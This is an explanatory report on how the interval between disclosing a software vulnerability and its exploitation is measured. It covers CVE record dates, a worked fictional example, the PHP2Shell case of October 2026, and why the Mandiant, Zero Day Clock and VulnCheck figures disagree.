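# Measuring how AI agents shorten the time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and its exploitation

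## The life of a software vulnerability and the dates it leaves behind

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another customer's files or taking over a server. The usual remedy is a patch, a software update that removes the flaw. Once a vulnerability is public, administrators install the patch on their machines, while attackers look for an exploit, a program or procedure that uses the flaw, and try it on machines that don't have the patch yet. AI models can now find such flaws and write exploits with little human help, so security researchers want to know how much time defenders still have and how much of any reduction is due to AI.

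Measuring how quickly a vulnerability is exploited requires subtracting one date from another, and most of the dates are missing. In 2015 Kymberlee Price and Jake Kouns listed nine dates in the life of a vulnerability and observed that vendors seldom publish them. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched open records for the dates of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of attack. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them, a patch date for 15.7%, and the date the vendor learned of the flaw for none.

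A made-up example shows how the gaps arise. Larkfile is a file-transfer server made by a small company that keeps the source code on a public website.

### From a mistake in the code to a CVE number

In March 2023 a Larkfile programmer adds a folder-sharing feature and leaves out a permission check. The company ships the feature in version 4.2. Nobody notices the mistake, so nobody records its date. Someone may later trace it through the history of the public code, but outsiders cannot do this for closed-source products. Public vulnerability records usually list the affected versions but not their release dates.

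On 9 January 2026 an independent researcher notices the missing check. Only her notes record that date, and she cannot know whether somebody else found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. The few published discovery dates are a poor guide to when a flaw was first found. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy identified 362 such dates, all but one from Red Hat, a company that packages and distributes Linux software. Red Hat's dates mark the day it learned of a flaw, and more than half of the 362 fall after the flaw was public.

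The researcher writes to the company on 12 January and gets a confirmation two days later. Both dates are recorded only in private correspondence. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), researchers commonly wait a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing details so that the vendor can prepare a patch. This agreed secrecy is called an embargo.

On 16 January the flaw gets a number. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each vulnerability one identifier and one public record, so that a vendor, a hospital and a security firm know they mean the same flaw. It authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign the identifiers. Microsoft and Google do this for their own products. Larkfile's maker is too small to be a CNA, so it asks an independent one, which reserves a number. The record is empty for now, and the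 US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) doesn't include reserved numbers. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) describes a real case that followed the same order. A CNA reserved CVE-2017-12628 for a flaw in the Apache James mail server in early August 2017 and published the description on 20 October, a day after the fixed version came out.

The reservation date becomes visible when the CNA publishes the record. According to the CVE Program's documentation of the record format, this date does not necessarily show when anyone discovered the flaw, told the vendor or disclosed it. Mosk treats the time from reservation to publication as a lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure. Some reserved numbers are never used. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) requires CNAs to reject them, and runZero's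 *All American CVE Rejects* counts 1,648 rejected numbers with a 2025 label, of which CNAs had withdrawn 1,545 before publishing anything about them.

### From the patch to the last unpatched machine

On 2 March a programmer adds the missing check to Larkfile's public code, where a careful reader could see it. Customers cannot install the patch until 10 March, when the company releases version 4.9.1.

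The CVE record may link to the patch, but its format has no field for the patch's release date. Of the 590 patch dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recovered, 532 came from Red Hat and Microsoft, which publish dated fixes in a machine-readable form. Red Hat's dates can still be late, because its package may come out months after the original project's release. Another 821 vulnerabilities had a link tagged as a patch but no date, so the 15.7% reflects how often patch dates are recorded and is far below the share of flaws that have patches.

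On 11 March the company publishes an advisory, a notice that names the flaw and the remedy. This is disclosure, the moment the vulnerability becomes public. The CNA publishes the CVE record the next day, following rules that recommend publication within 24 hours of disclosure and require it within 72. The record carries its publication date and, if the CNA fills it in, a separate date for the first public disclosure. No other stage has such regular records, which is much of the reason measurements so often start here.

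Five days later, another researcher posts exploit code online to demonstrate the flaw. Archives such as Exploit-DB keep the dates of these postings, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a posting for 36.4% of the vulnerabilities they studied. A posting does not prove that the code works, and an exploit that a criminal group writes for its own use leaves no public date.

Attackers begin exploiting the flaw before the posting. On 14 March, one of them copies files from an accounting firm where nobody reads the server's logs. On 19 March, a honeypot, a decoy machine that a security company runs to attract attacks, records an attempt. On 23 March, the flaw appears in a known-exploited catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. Only the attacker knows about the 14 March theft, so dating rules determine whether the recorded start of exploitation is 19 March or 23 March.

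The best-known catalogue belongs to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each listed vulnerability to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks, and a clear remedy such as a vendor's update. Failed attempts count as attacks, even against a honeypot, but scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing exploit code do not. The catalogue is primarily for federal agencies, since CISA's directives require them to deal with dangerous flaws. CISA (2026) revised that requirement on 10 June 2026. The catalogue held 1,766 entries in early November. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger one, and Mosk counts 5,718 vulnerabilities in the two together.

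The number of vulnerabilities in a catalogue of exploited flaws depends on who was looking for attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities added in six months, and 79 different sources were the first to report an attack on at least one of them. VulnCheck saw 61 of the vulnerabilities exploited on vulnerable machines that it runs as bait, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. The dates also need care, because for 2,401 of the vulnerabilities that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined, the earliest available "attack date" was the day a catalogue listed the flaw.

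The Larkfile vulnerability has no single end date, because users install the fix at different times. A hospital installs version 4.9.1 on 20 April, while a warehouse runs the old version for years. Any records they keep of this are private. Mosk can observe when vendors issue fixes but not when users install them, and acknowledges this limitation. Slow installation is common. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

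### When the stages change places

Larkfile's vulnerability went through its stages in the textbook order, with the patch first, then disclosure, then attacks. Plenty of others do not.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before anyone has disclosed or patched it. An n-day is already public, and attackers can use it on any system without the patch. Attackers broke into the accounting firm with an n-day. Definitions vary slightly. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) count a vulnerability as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public. They tracked 90 of these in 2025. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, uses the term for any vulnerability without a patch, attacked or not. A flaw that is public but unpatched can therefore be an n-day in one set of figures and a zero-day in another.

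One of Google's cases shows how late the evidence can arrive. By 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch, attackers were using one or both of two flaws in its E-Business Suite, a package for running company operations. Suspicious activity went back to 10 July, but Google's analysts began tracking the extortion campaign that followed only in late September. Delays can be much longer. In a 2012 study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. Of the exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, about 23% had evidence of attack dating from the day of CVE publication or earlier.

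Disclosure can also come before the patch. Under the CVE rules, CNAs assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, and *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) describes six vulnerabilities that became public a median of 63 days before their patches. The study selected slow cases, so this median does not represent the typical delay.

In open source software, the more common reversal is that a patch appears in public code before anyone announces that it matters for security. *SPI* (2021) cites an estimate that developers patch almost 70% of open source vulnerabilities before they reach the vulnerability databases. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) reports that the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman put the average time from a kernel fix to its CVE number at 100 days. It also cautions that such calculations can be off, because the date on a code change may not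 be the day outsiders could first see it.

*Open or Sneaky?* (2021) examined 44 fixes that had waited unusually long for a release. In 27 cases, the advisory appeared only after the fixed version was released, and in ten of those it appeared at least a year later. In eight other cases, the advisory appeared when the fix was in the code but not yet in any release, so users were warned before they could install a fixed version. Some projects try to shorten this wait. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) found that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released a new version an average of seven days after a security patch, compared with about twenty days after other changes.

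### Why a patch helps attackers as well as defenders

A patch changes the faulty code, so comparing the old and new versions of the program shows roughly where the flaw was. The advisory narrows the search. A CVE record must name at least one affected product and, where the CNA knows it, the type or cause of the flaw. Administrators need this information to tell whether they are at risk, but it can't be published to them alone. Bilge and Dumitraş found that the volume of attacks on the 18 vulnerabilities they studied rose up to 100,000-fold after disclosure.

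Developers can try to hide a security fix by obscuring the description of the change. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) found that this does not hide much, because off-the-shelf machine learning could still pick out security patches from details such as who wrote them. It recommended keeping such patches out of public code until release. The idea of using machines to search patches for hidden flaws therefore dates back some fifteen years, well before the current AI models. Obscuring the description also gives users less reason to install an update quickly, because they do not know that it closes a vulnerability.

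Machines can now do more of the work. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a program for running code, to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. Mosk gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic offered to selected firms in April 2026. Given a short instruction and access to a program, it reads the code, tests hypotheses about where the program might fail and returns a report with a working exploit. This used to take a skilled researcher weeks. Vendors can use such agents to find flaws before anyone else does, and attackers can use them to get from a public patch to an exploit sooner. Murphy and Stone expect attackers to do this, while Charrier and colleagues expect both uses.

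### The intervals between the dates

Agents could therefore speed up some stages but not others, and a single figure for "the time to attack" would hide the difference. Dividing that time into four intervals keeps the stages separate.

| Interval | What it measures | Larkfile |
|---|---|---|
| Report to disclosure | How long the vendor and the finder keep the flaw secret | 12 January to 11 March: 58 days |
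| Disclosure to exploit code | How soon someone publishes a way to use the flaw | 11 to 16 March: 5 days |
| Disclosure to first known exploitation | How soon anyone has evidence of a real attack | 11 to 19 March: 8 days |
| Patch release to installation | How long one organisation takes to protect itself | 10 March to 20 April: 41 days at the hospital |

The third interval, time-to-exploit, is the one in most headlines. It is negative when attackers used the flaw before disclosure. It also depends on how well people watch for attacks. If the accounting firm had read its logs and reported the theft, Larkfile's time-to-exploit would be three days instead of eight, even though the attackers would have been no faster.

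## When exploitation counts as having begun

Analysts can in good faith choose different events as the start of exploitation, and the choice changes the time-to-exploit. Larkfile's figure of eight days ends with an attempt on a honeypot, which shows only that somebody tried. An analyst working from the catalogue would have recorded twelve days, and one who required a known victim would have had no figure.

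The PHP2Shell case from October 2026 shows how much the choice matters. PHP2Shell is the nickname for two vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. They let an outsider take over a server without logging in. Within ten days of their disclosure, companies and officials had given half a dozen dates for the start of exploitation.

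### Five events with one name

Security reports use the word "exploitation" for at least five events, and each needs different evidence.

An exploit exists once someone has written code that works. The evidence is the code and a test of it, which only the author has unless she publishes them. For example, the security firm Trail of Bits built an exploit for PHP2Shell and kept it private. Outsiders know it exists because the firm told people, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

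Establishing that an exploit was attempted takes much less evidence than establishing that it succeeded, since a log entry showing a request that matches the exploit is enough. Anyone with a honeypot can collect these entries, as can a company that carries traffic for many websites.

A decoy can show that an attempt succeeded only if it runs the vulnerable software and records what happens on the machine afterwards. Many decoys only imitate a vulnerable server. The security company OffSeq uses this kind, and its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) warns that they can capture attempts but cannot be exploited. The security company GreyNoise runs some sensors that are vulnerable, and its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts an exploitation as confirmed only when the web server on one of these sensors has run operating-system commands.

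Confirming a victim requires traces of the attack from a system in real use, which usually only the victim and hired investigators can examine. The investigators must also establish that the attacker used the particular flaw, because the attacker may have come in another way.

Finally, a catalogue lists the CVE. Everyone can see the listing, but outsiders often cannot see the evidence behind it.

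### Attempts before disclosure

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz found the PHP flaws in August 2026, working with Patch the Planet, an OpenAI project. The PHP Foundation planned to release patches and disclose the flaws on 21 October. PHP's numbering authority reserved the CVE numbers on 12 October and published the first record at 13:48 UTC on 21 October. That record therefore appeared less than nine days after the numbers were reserved, although the researchers had known about the flaws since August.

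On 17 October, MadPot, Amazon's network of honeypots, received a request designed to exploit the flaws. On 20 October, a pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News leaked some of the details. OffSeq's decoys logged their first suspicious request at 21:57 UTC that evening, about sixteen hours before the patches came out. From about 02:00 on 21 October, twelve hours before the scheduled disclosure, Amazon saw several different exploits in use.

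The number of attempts then rose quickly. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The count reached hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the time Prince posted the figures late that day.

Amazon concluded that the 17 October request probably came from an attacker, because the sender had used a commercial anonymisation network. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since security testers use such networks too. Amazon could not tell how the sender had learned about flaws that were still secret. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) adds that nobody knows whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system.

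Some headlines dropped that uncertainty. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, summarised the same finding more carefully as "initial attempts" on 17 October. Amazon itself described the flaws as "being broadly exploited in the wild". On 22 October, however, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none of the millions of attempts had yet worked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Both statements can be true, because Amazon was describing attempts rather than successful break-ins. By then, Defiant, which protects more than 5 million WordPress sites, had blocked over 74,000 attempts and probes and knew of no compromised site.

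The date to measure from is also debatable. The first attempt came four days before the planned disclosure on 21 October and three days before the leak, which made some of the details public.

### The first confirmed break-in

On 23 October, Unit 42, the research division of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, reported an attack on a European government agency and linked it to the PHP flaws. It withdrew the report two days later. Alspach (2026) explains in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that Unit 42's researchers had seen an attack on a server with a vulnerable PHP application and assumed that the attacker had used the flaws to get in, but could not confirm this. A table of first victims that included this attack on 24 October would have needed correcting the next day.

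The first well-documented success came on 24 October, when honeypots (decoy machines) run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded attackers launching 35 commands. Karimi had evidence tying the captured requests to what then happened on the machines. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also warned that the machines' configuration favoured the attack. His result shows that attackers could use at least one of the flaws, but not how often they would succeed elsewhere.

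GreyNoise's vulnerable sensors recorded their first success on the morning of 28 October. By that evening, the company had counted 209,276 attempts and two successes. These counts can't be used to calculate a success rate, because only attempts that reached a vulnerable sensor could have succeeded. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) put GreyNoise's total a day later at six or more successes. By GreyNoise's definition, these took place on its own sensors, not on victims' systems.

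The first confirmed victims were organisations using one make of firewall. On 25 October, the Israeli security company Dream found an attacker's files, including logs of successful break-ins. It published its findings the next day in *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (Dream Research, 2026). The attacker had combined the PHP flaws with a separate flaw in Linux. Greig reports 24 compromised firewalls and dates most of the attacks to 23 and 24 October.

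At first, the only evidence for this was Dream's reading of an attacker's logs, and Dream named neither the firewall's maker nor the victims. On the afternoon of 26 October, SC Media UK still knew of no public report of a successful attack. By 30 October, Palo Alto Networks had confirmed that a suspected state-linked attacker was using a combination of exploits against a small number of its customers' firewalls, as Jones (2026) reported in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*. The company's researchers had earlier withdrawn the first report of a victim, and this was the first to be confirmed.

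The earliest confirmed compromise dates from about 23 October. It became public on 26 October, and the manufacturer had confirmed it by 30 October. The table gives the number of days since disclosure on 21 October.

| Event taken as the start | Who could see it at the time | Date | Time-to-exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known attempt on a decoy | Amazon | 17 October | −4 days |
| Several exploits in use | Amazon and other sensor operators | 21 October, from 02:00 UTC | 0 days (12 hours before disclosure) |
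| First confirmed break-ins | The attacker | 23–24 October | +2 or +3 days |
| First documented success on a decoy | Karimi | 24 October | +3 days |
| Listing in CISA's catalogue | Everyone | 26 October | +5 days |
| Manufacturer's confirmation of victims | Everyone | By 30 October | +9 days |

Counting exploit code held by the finders would move the first date back much further. Riley writes that the August audit, about two months before disclosure, showed the flaws could be exploited in practice. Few people would call that an attack, but it fits a definition under which exploitation starts when an exploit exists.

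The choice of event thus changes the result by thirteen days, even without the August work. The first attempt is the better event for measuring when attackers began trying, and the first break-in for judging when an unpatched server was in real danger. The date of the first break-in is likely to be too late, however, because break-ins can go unnoticed. Dream learned of the firewall attacks only because it found the attacker's files, and a more careful attacker might have left none. The danger also varied by product. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that some 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected, but that no WordPress site was known to have been compromised by 30 October.

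### How the catalogues date their entries

Each entry in CISA's catalogue records the date CISA added it but has no field for the date of the first attack. CISA added the PHP flaws on 26 October, so the resulting five-day interval includes the time CISA needed to obtain and accept evidence of exploitation.

That evidence is hard to identify. CISA's published criteria accept a failed attempt on a honeypot, so Amazon's report, which was public by 22 October, seems to have been enough. Yet CISA said that week that it had not seen the flaws exploited. Constantin notes that when CISA listed them, it cited active exploitation but did not name victims or describe its evidence. Karimi's findings and Dream's report were public by the end of that day, and CISA may also have had its own information. It declined to comment on Dream's report. On 28 October, CISA listed the Linux flaw from the firewall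 attacks, four or five days after most of those attacks.

VulnCheck also records when it adds an entry, but it links the entry to dated reports of exploitation, so an analyst can use the date of the evidence instead. For PHP2Shell, exploitation began four days before disclosure according to the date of Amazon's evidence, but five days after according to CISA's listing date.

A listing date normally falls after the first attack, so using it in place of the attack date, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy often had to, makes attackers look slower than they were.

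### Why more sensors give earlier dates

First known exploitation is the earliest date that any observer can supply. If *n* observers first saw attacks on dates *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ, then the first known date is

min(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ).

Adding another observer either leaves the earliest reported exploitation date unchanged or moves it earlier. Only a correction can move it later, as happened when Unit 42 withdrew its report.

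PHP2Shell shows how the start date depends on which sensors are used, because several sensor networks published their first sightings. With GreyNoise's sensors alone, the earliest related activity would be at 08:36 UTC on 21 October, about five hours before disclosure. That activity came from software that labelled itself a scanner, and CISA does not count scanning as exploitation. OffSeq's decoys recorded activity on the evening of 20 October, and Amazon's recorded it on the 17th. The attackers' behaviour is the same whichever date is used. The date of the first successful attack also depends on the sensors, since GreyNoise's alone would put it on 28 October and Karimi's honeypots put it on 24 October.

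The number of recorded attempts also depends on the sensors. By the morning of 26 October, the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Two days later, GreyNoise had recorded four times as many attempts from only 414 addresses, while Cloudflare had counted millions on the first day. These totals are a poor guide to the number of attackers. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media UK that many attempts, an exploit that works on one particular server, and mass exploitation across many configurations are three different things.

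The recorded date of first exploitation can also change long after the event. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reports that MadPot had recorded attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix networking products before the flaw was disclosed. Citrix released the patch on 17 June 2025 (Petri, *Amazon Discloses Sophisticated Zero-Day Attacks Targeting Cisco and Citrix Systems*). Amazon's finding was in the news on 12 November (Decipher, *APT Targets Cisco and Citrix Zero Days*, 2025). Anyone who calculated the flaw's time-to-exploit that summer did not have this finding.

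Some delay in recognising exploitation is unavoidable, because a honeypot can store an odd request on the day it arrives, but its operator may not recognise the target until the flaw is known. Exploitation dates for recent vulnerabilities are therefore especially provisional. Steady growth in the number of sensors could also make time-to-exploit appear to fall over the years even if attackers got no faster.

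### What AI did in the PHP case

Accounts differ on AI's part in finding the flaws. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) groups them with "AI-discovered flaws". Poireault credits the discovery to researchers at Calif and Wiz, in collaboration with OpenAI's project. Riley describes an OpenAI-funded audit that used an AI model to show that the flaws could be exploited in practice. AI therefore helped show that the flaws were dangerous, but it is less clear how much of the original search the model did.

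Even less is known about who sent the 17 October request. The sender could have learned of the flaws from someone inside the embargo, or found them independently, with or without AI. The honeypot record would look the same in each case.

The firewall attacks offer more evidence, but it is indirect. On the attacker's systems, Dream Research found an installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and an AI-powered attack tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Its researchers had no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit, but they thought the style and consistency of about 40 accompanying scripts suggested AI assistance. They did not think the operation was fully autonomous. The installed tools show that the attacker had access to AI, and coding style is weak evidence of authorship. The description at the top of Jones's article, "AI-enabled campaign",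 is fair if it means that AI tools were present, but the evidence does not establish that AI made the attack faster.

The campaign's timing is also uncertain. Dream Research dates the start of the attacker's setup to 8 October, thirteen days before disclosure. If that setup included work on the PHP flaws, the attacker had a long head start, and the two days between disclosure and the first break-ins don't show how fast the attack was developed. If it only meant preparing servers, the attacker may have gone from the leak to a working attack in about three days.

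The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reported signs that the attackers had used AI agents in the European case that Unit 42 withdrew. They may have done so, but the case has no confirmed link to the PHP flaws, so it is not evidence that agents shortened the time to exploit them.

Defenders were using AI as well. Jake Knott, head of threat intelligence at the security company watchTowr, described "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", meaning money set aside for running AI models. On 26 October, five days after disclosure, he was asked whether attackers could now reliably break into servers at random and answered with "a firm 'No.'" By then, Trail of Bits had its private exploit, which its chief executive called "production-grade", and the firewall attacker had broken in with a different,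 unpublished one.

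## Time-to-exploit: the published figures and their biases

The published figures are averages of time-to-exploit over many vulnerabilities, so the analyst also has to decide which vulnerabilities to include, which year each belongs to, and whether to use the mean or the median. For 2025, three datasets give −7, 0 and 120 days.

### Mandiant's mean

The figure of −7 days comes from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for its clients. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives Mandiant's means as 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a personal web page, gives 44 days for 2020. The mean fell to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's own estimate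 of −7 days for 2025.

Mandiant measures time-to-exploit from the release of the patch, while most others measure it from disclosure. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes the 2023 figure as the average time to exploitation "before or after a patch is released", and Kutscher explains the −7 in the same terms. The two starting points are one day apart for Larkfile, but they would be two months apart for a flaw that was public for two months before it was patched.

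Counting from the patch also makes the result depend on how quickly the vendor releases it. Suppose attackers start using a secret flaw on 1 May and the vendor releases a patch on 11 May, so *T* is −10. If the vendor had released the patch on 31 May, *T* would have been −30, although the attackers started on the same day. Slower patches could therefore push the mean from −1 to −7 without any change in attackers' behavior. A flaw that still has no patch has no *T*. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, the research unit that tracks attackers for Google, notes that every zero-day in its 2025 data has a patch.

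Zero-days have a large effect on this mean. In a post for Google's security community, matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, gives the 2023 sample as 138 vulnerabilities, of which attackers exploited 97 before a patch was available and 41 afterwards. That makes 70% zero-days, compared with 61% to 62% in earlier years according to CPO Magazine. If *p* is the share of zero-days, *z* their mean and *n* the mean for the rest, then the overall mean is

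*pz* + (1 − *p*)*n*.

With invented values of *z* = −30 days and *n* = 60 days, a zero-day share of 62% gives a mean of about 4 days, and a share of 70% gives −3 days. The mean falls by about seven days even though neither kind of attack has become faster. Help Net Security attributes the actual drop in 2023 partly to a larger share of zero-days and partly to quicker attacks on n-days, most of which came within a month of the patch.

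Excluding outliers affects the mean even more. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, Mandiant left 15 outliers out of its 2023 calculation, and including them raises the mean from 5 days to 47. If the calculation otherwise used all 138 flaws, those 15 must have averaged about 390 days. Leaving them out lowered the mean by 42 days, which is more than the 27-day fall since 2021–22 that made the news. The years are comparable only if Mandiant treated outliers the same way each time.

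CPO Magazine also reports that Mandiant's dates of first exploitation are partly estimates, often known only to the month or the quarter. Random errors in these dates largely cancel out over a hundred cases, but a rule for filling in the missing day can bias them all in the same direction. Using the first of the month instead of the last would make attackers look about a month faster in those cases, a large shift compared with the six-day change from −1 to −7.

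Kutscher takes the mean of −7 days to mean that "exploitation is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". The claim is probably true of the flaws Mandiant tracks, but the share of zero-days is better evidence for it than the mean. If nine flaws were attacked 30 days after their patches and one was attacked 400 days before, the mean would be −13 days, even though defenders would have had a month to patch nine of the ten.

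*T* also doesn't show when most attackers exploited a flaw, because it is based only on the first attacker. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the July 2025 patch and three more did so afterward. The patch was available in time for anyone the later groups attacked.

### Google's count for 2026

The same company's newest analysis is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. The group counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to about 18 (Greig, 2026). Over the same eight months, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740 (Greig, 2026).

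Google attributes the increase in exploitation to quick, targeted use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". For example, one group of attackers was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

Mandiant's mean could rise in 2026 if n-days like this one account for most of the growth. A flaw attacked four days after its patch raises an average of −7 days, so the mean could improve even in a year when attackers exploited more flaws and gave defenders less time to install each patch. For the same reason, I would not rely on xm4ch1ne's projection of −10 days for 2026, which continues the earlier fall.

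### The Zero Day Clock's median

The median time-to-exploit of 0 days for 2025 comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website that collects vulnerabilities and the dates of their first exploits. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reproduces the site's data as of 1 July 2026, covering 3,549 pairs of a CVE and an exploit from ten sources. The median fell from 771 days for vulnerabilities disclosed in 2018 to 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and 0 for 2025. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells AI-based defences for robots, and uses the data to argue that EU product-security law is out of date.

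The Clock's end date is the date of the first public exploit recorded in its sources. Some of those sources, such as CISA's, catalogue real attacks. Others, such as Exploit-DB and the testing toolkit Metasploit, collect exploit code, which is not evidence of an attack. For Larkfile, the Clock would stop on 16 March, when a researcher posted exploit code, three days before the first known attack.

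Mayoral-Vilches points out that a median of exactly 0 is partly due to rounding, because most dates have no time of day and a same-day exploit counts as zero. The mean for 2025 was higher, between a week and a month, because a minority of slow cases raises the mean much more than the median.

### VulnCheck's newly listed vulnerabilities

VulnCheck groups vulnerabilities by the date it added them to its catalogue, whatever their age. Of those added in 2025, 28.93% had evidence of attack on or before the day of CVE publication. For those added in the first half of 2026, that share fell to about 23%, and the median time from publication to evidence of attack also fell, from 120 days to 80.

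These two changes point in opposite directions but are compatible, because the share depends only on the fastest cases. Of the 495 vulnerabilities in the half-year figures, VulnCheck places the exploitation of 116 on or before the day of publication and of 75 in the following 31 days. Another 156 had been public for between 32 days and a year, and 148, or 30%, for longer than that. The median, which is the middle case, therefore falls in the group between 32 days and a year, and it can move a long way within that group while the number of immediate attacks goes down.

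The end point of VulnCheck's interval is less clear. The company says it used the earliest evidence of exploitation, but it also describes the median as the time until a flaw enters the catalogue, which can happen later.

Grouping by listing date has its own bias, because growth in disclosures lowers the median age. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of each year's vulnerabilities in the first year after disclosure and another 1% in the second. With 10,000 disclosures a year, the catalogue gains 100 young flaws and 100 old ones annually. If disclosures double, it gains 200 young flaws and 100 old ones the next year, and the median age drops even though attackers are no faster at exploiting any given flaw. CVE volume grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which may explain some of the fall from 120 days to 80.

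### How one year gives three results

Nine invented vulnerabilities can produce all three figures for 2025. Each is patched on the day it is disclosed, and attackers first exploit all nine in 2025. Four become public that year, with *T* values of −40, −3, 3 and 12 days. The other five become public in earlier years, with values of 120, 300, 500, 900 and 1,500 days.

The four new flaws have a mean time-to-exploit of −7 and a median of 0, while the median for all nine flaws is 120. All three figures are correct, and the attackers are the same throughout.

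The real series also differ in their sources and in the dates they use, as the Larkfile example shows.

| Series | Counts from | Counts to | Vulnerabilities included | Average | 2025 | Larkfile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known exploitation | Those that Mandiant tracked as exploited | Mean | −7 days | 9 days |
| Zero Day Clock | Disclosure | First recorded exploit, including public code | Those disclosed in the year | Median | 0 days | 5 days |
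| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Those newly listed in the year | Median | 120 days | 7 days |

A figure from one row therefore can't extend or correct a series in another.

### Which vulnerabilities get into the data

All three series leave out vulnerabilities with no known exploitation, which make up nearly all vulnerabilities. Mayoral-Vilches puts the exploited share of CVEs in the Clock's data at about 1.5% at first and under 1% now. The number of flaws VulnCheck lists in a period, as a share of the CVEs published in that period, fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. A median of 0 days therefore measures how soon an exploit appeared for the small minority of flaws that had one, not how likely a newly disclosed flaw is to be attacked.

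The kinds of flaws in that minority have changed too. VulnCheck links a jump in exploited CVEs from 2024 onwards to three companies, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins. In the first half of 2026, content management systems such as WordPress accounted for a third of the newly listed flaws, and Patchstack and Wordfence were the first to report attacks on 90 of the 495. If attackers exploit plugin flaws sooner than, say, flaws in industrial equipment, adding more plugin flaws lowers the average time-to-exploit.

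The way CVE records are created can also shorten *T*. Sometimes a company publishes a record because it has noticed attacks on a flaw that has no CVE number, so the attacks necessarily come before publication. VulnCheck itself published the records for 34 of the 495 flaws, but it does not say how many of those it published in response to attacks.

The Zero Day Clock has changed its sources over time. Earlier versions relied more on Exploit-DB and Metasploit, while its current notes list the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues, with dates for the older years from VulnCheck's archive of exploit code. Mayoral-Vilches found that the yearly values shift by a few percent between versions, which is small compared with a fall from 771 days to 0. But that comparison covers only the website's own recalculations, and does not show what the 2018 median would be if today's sensors had existed then.

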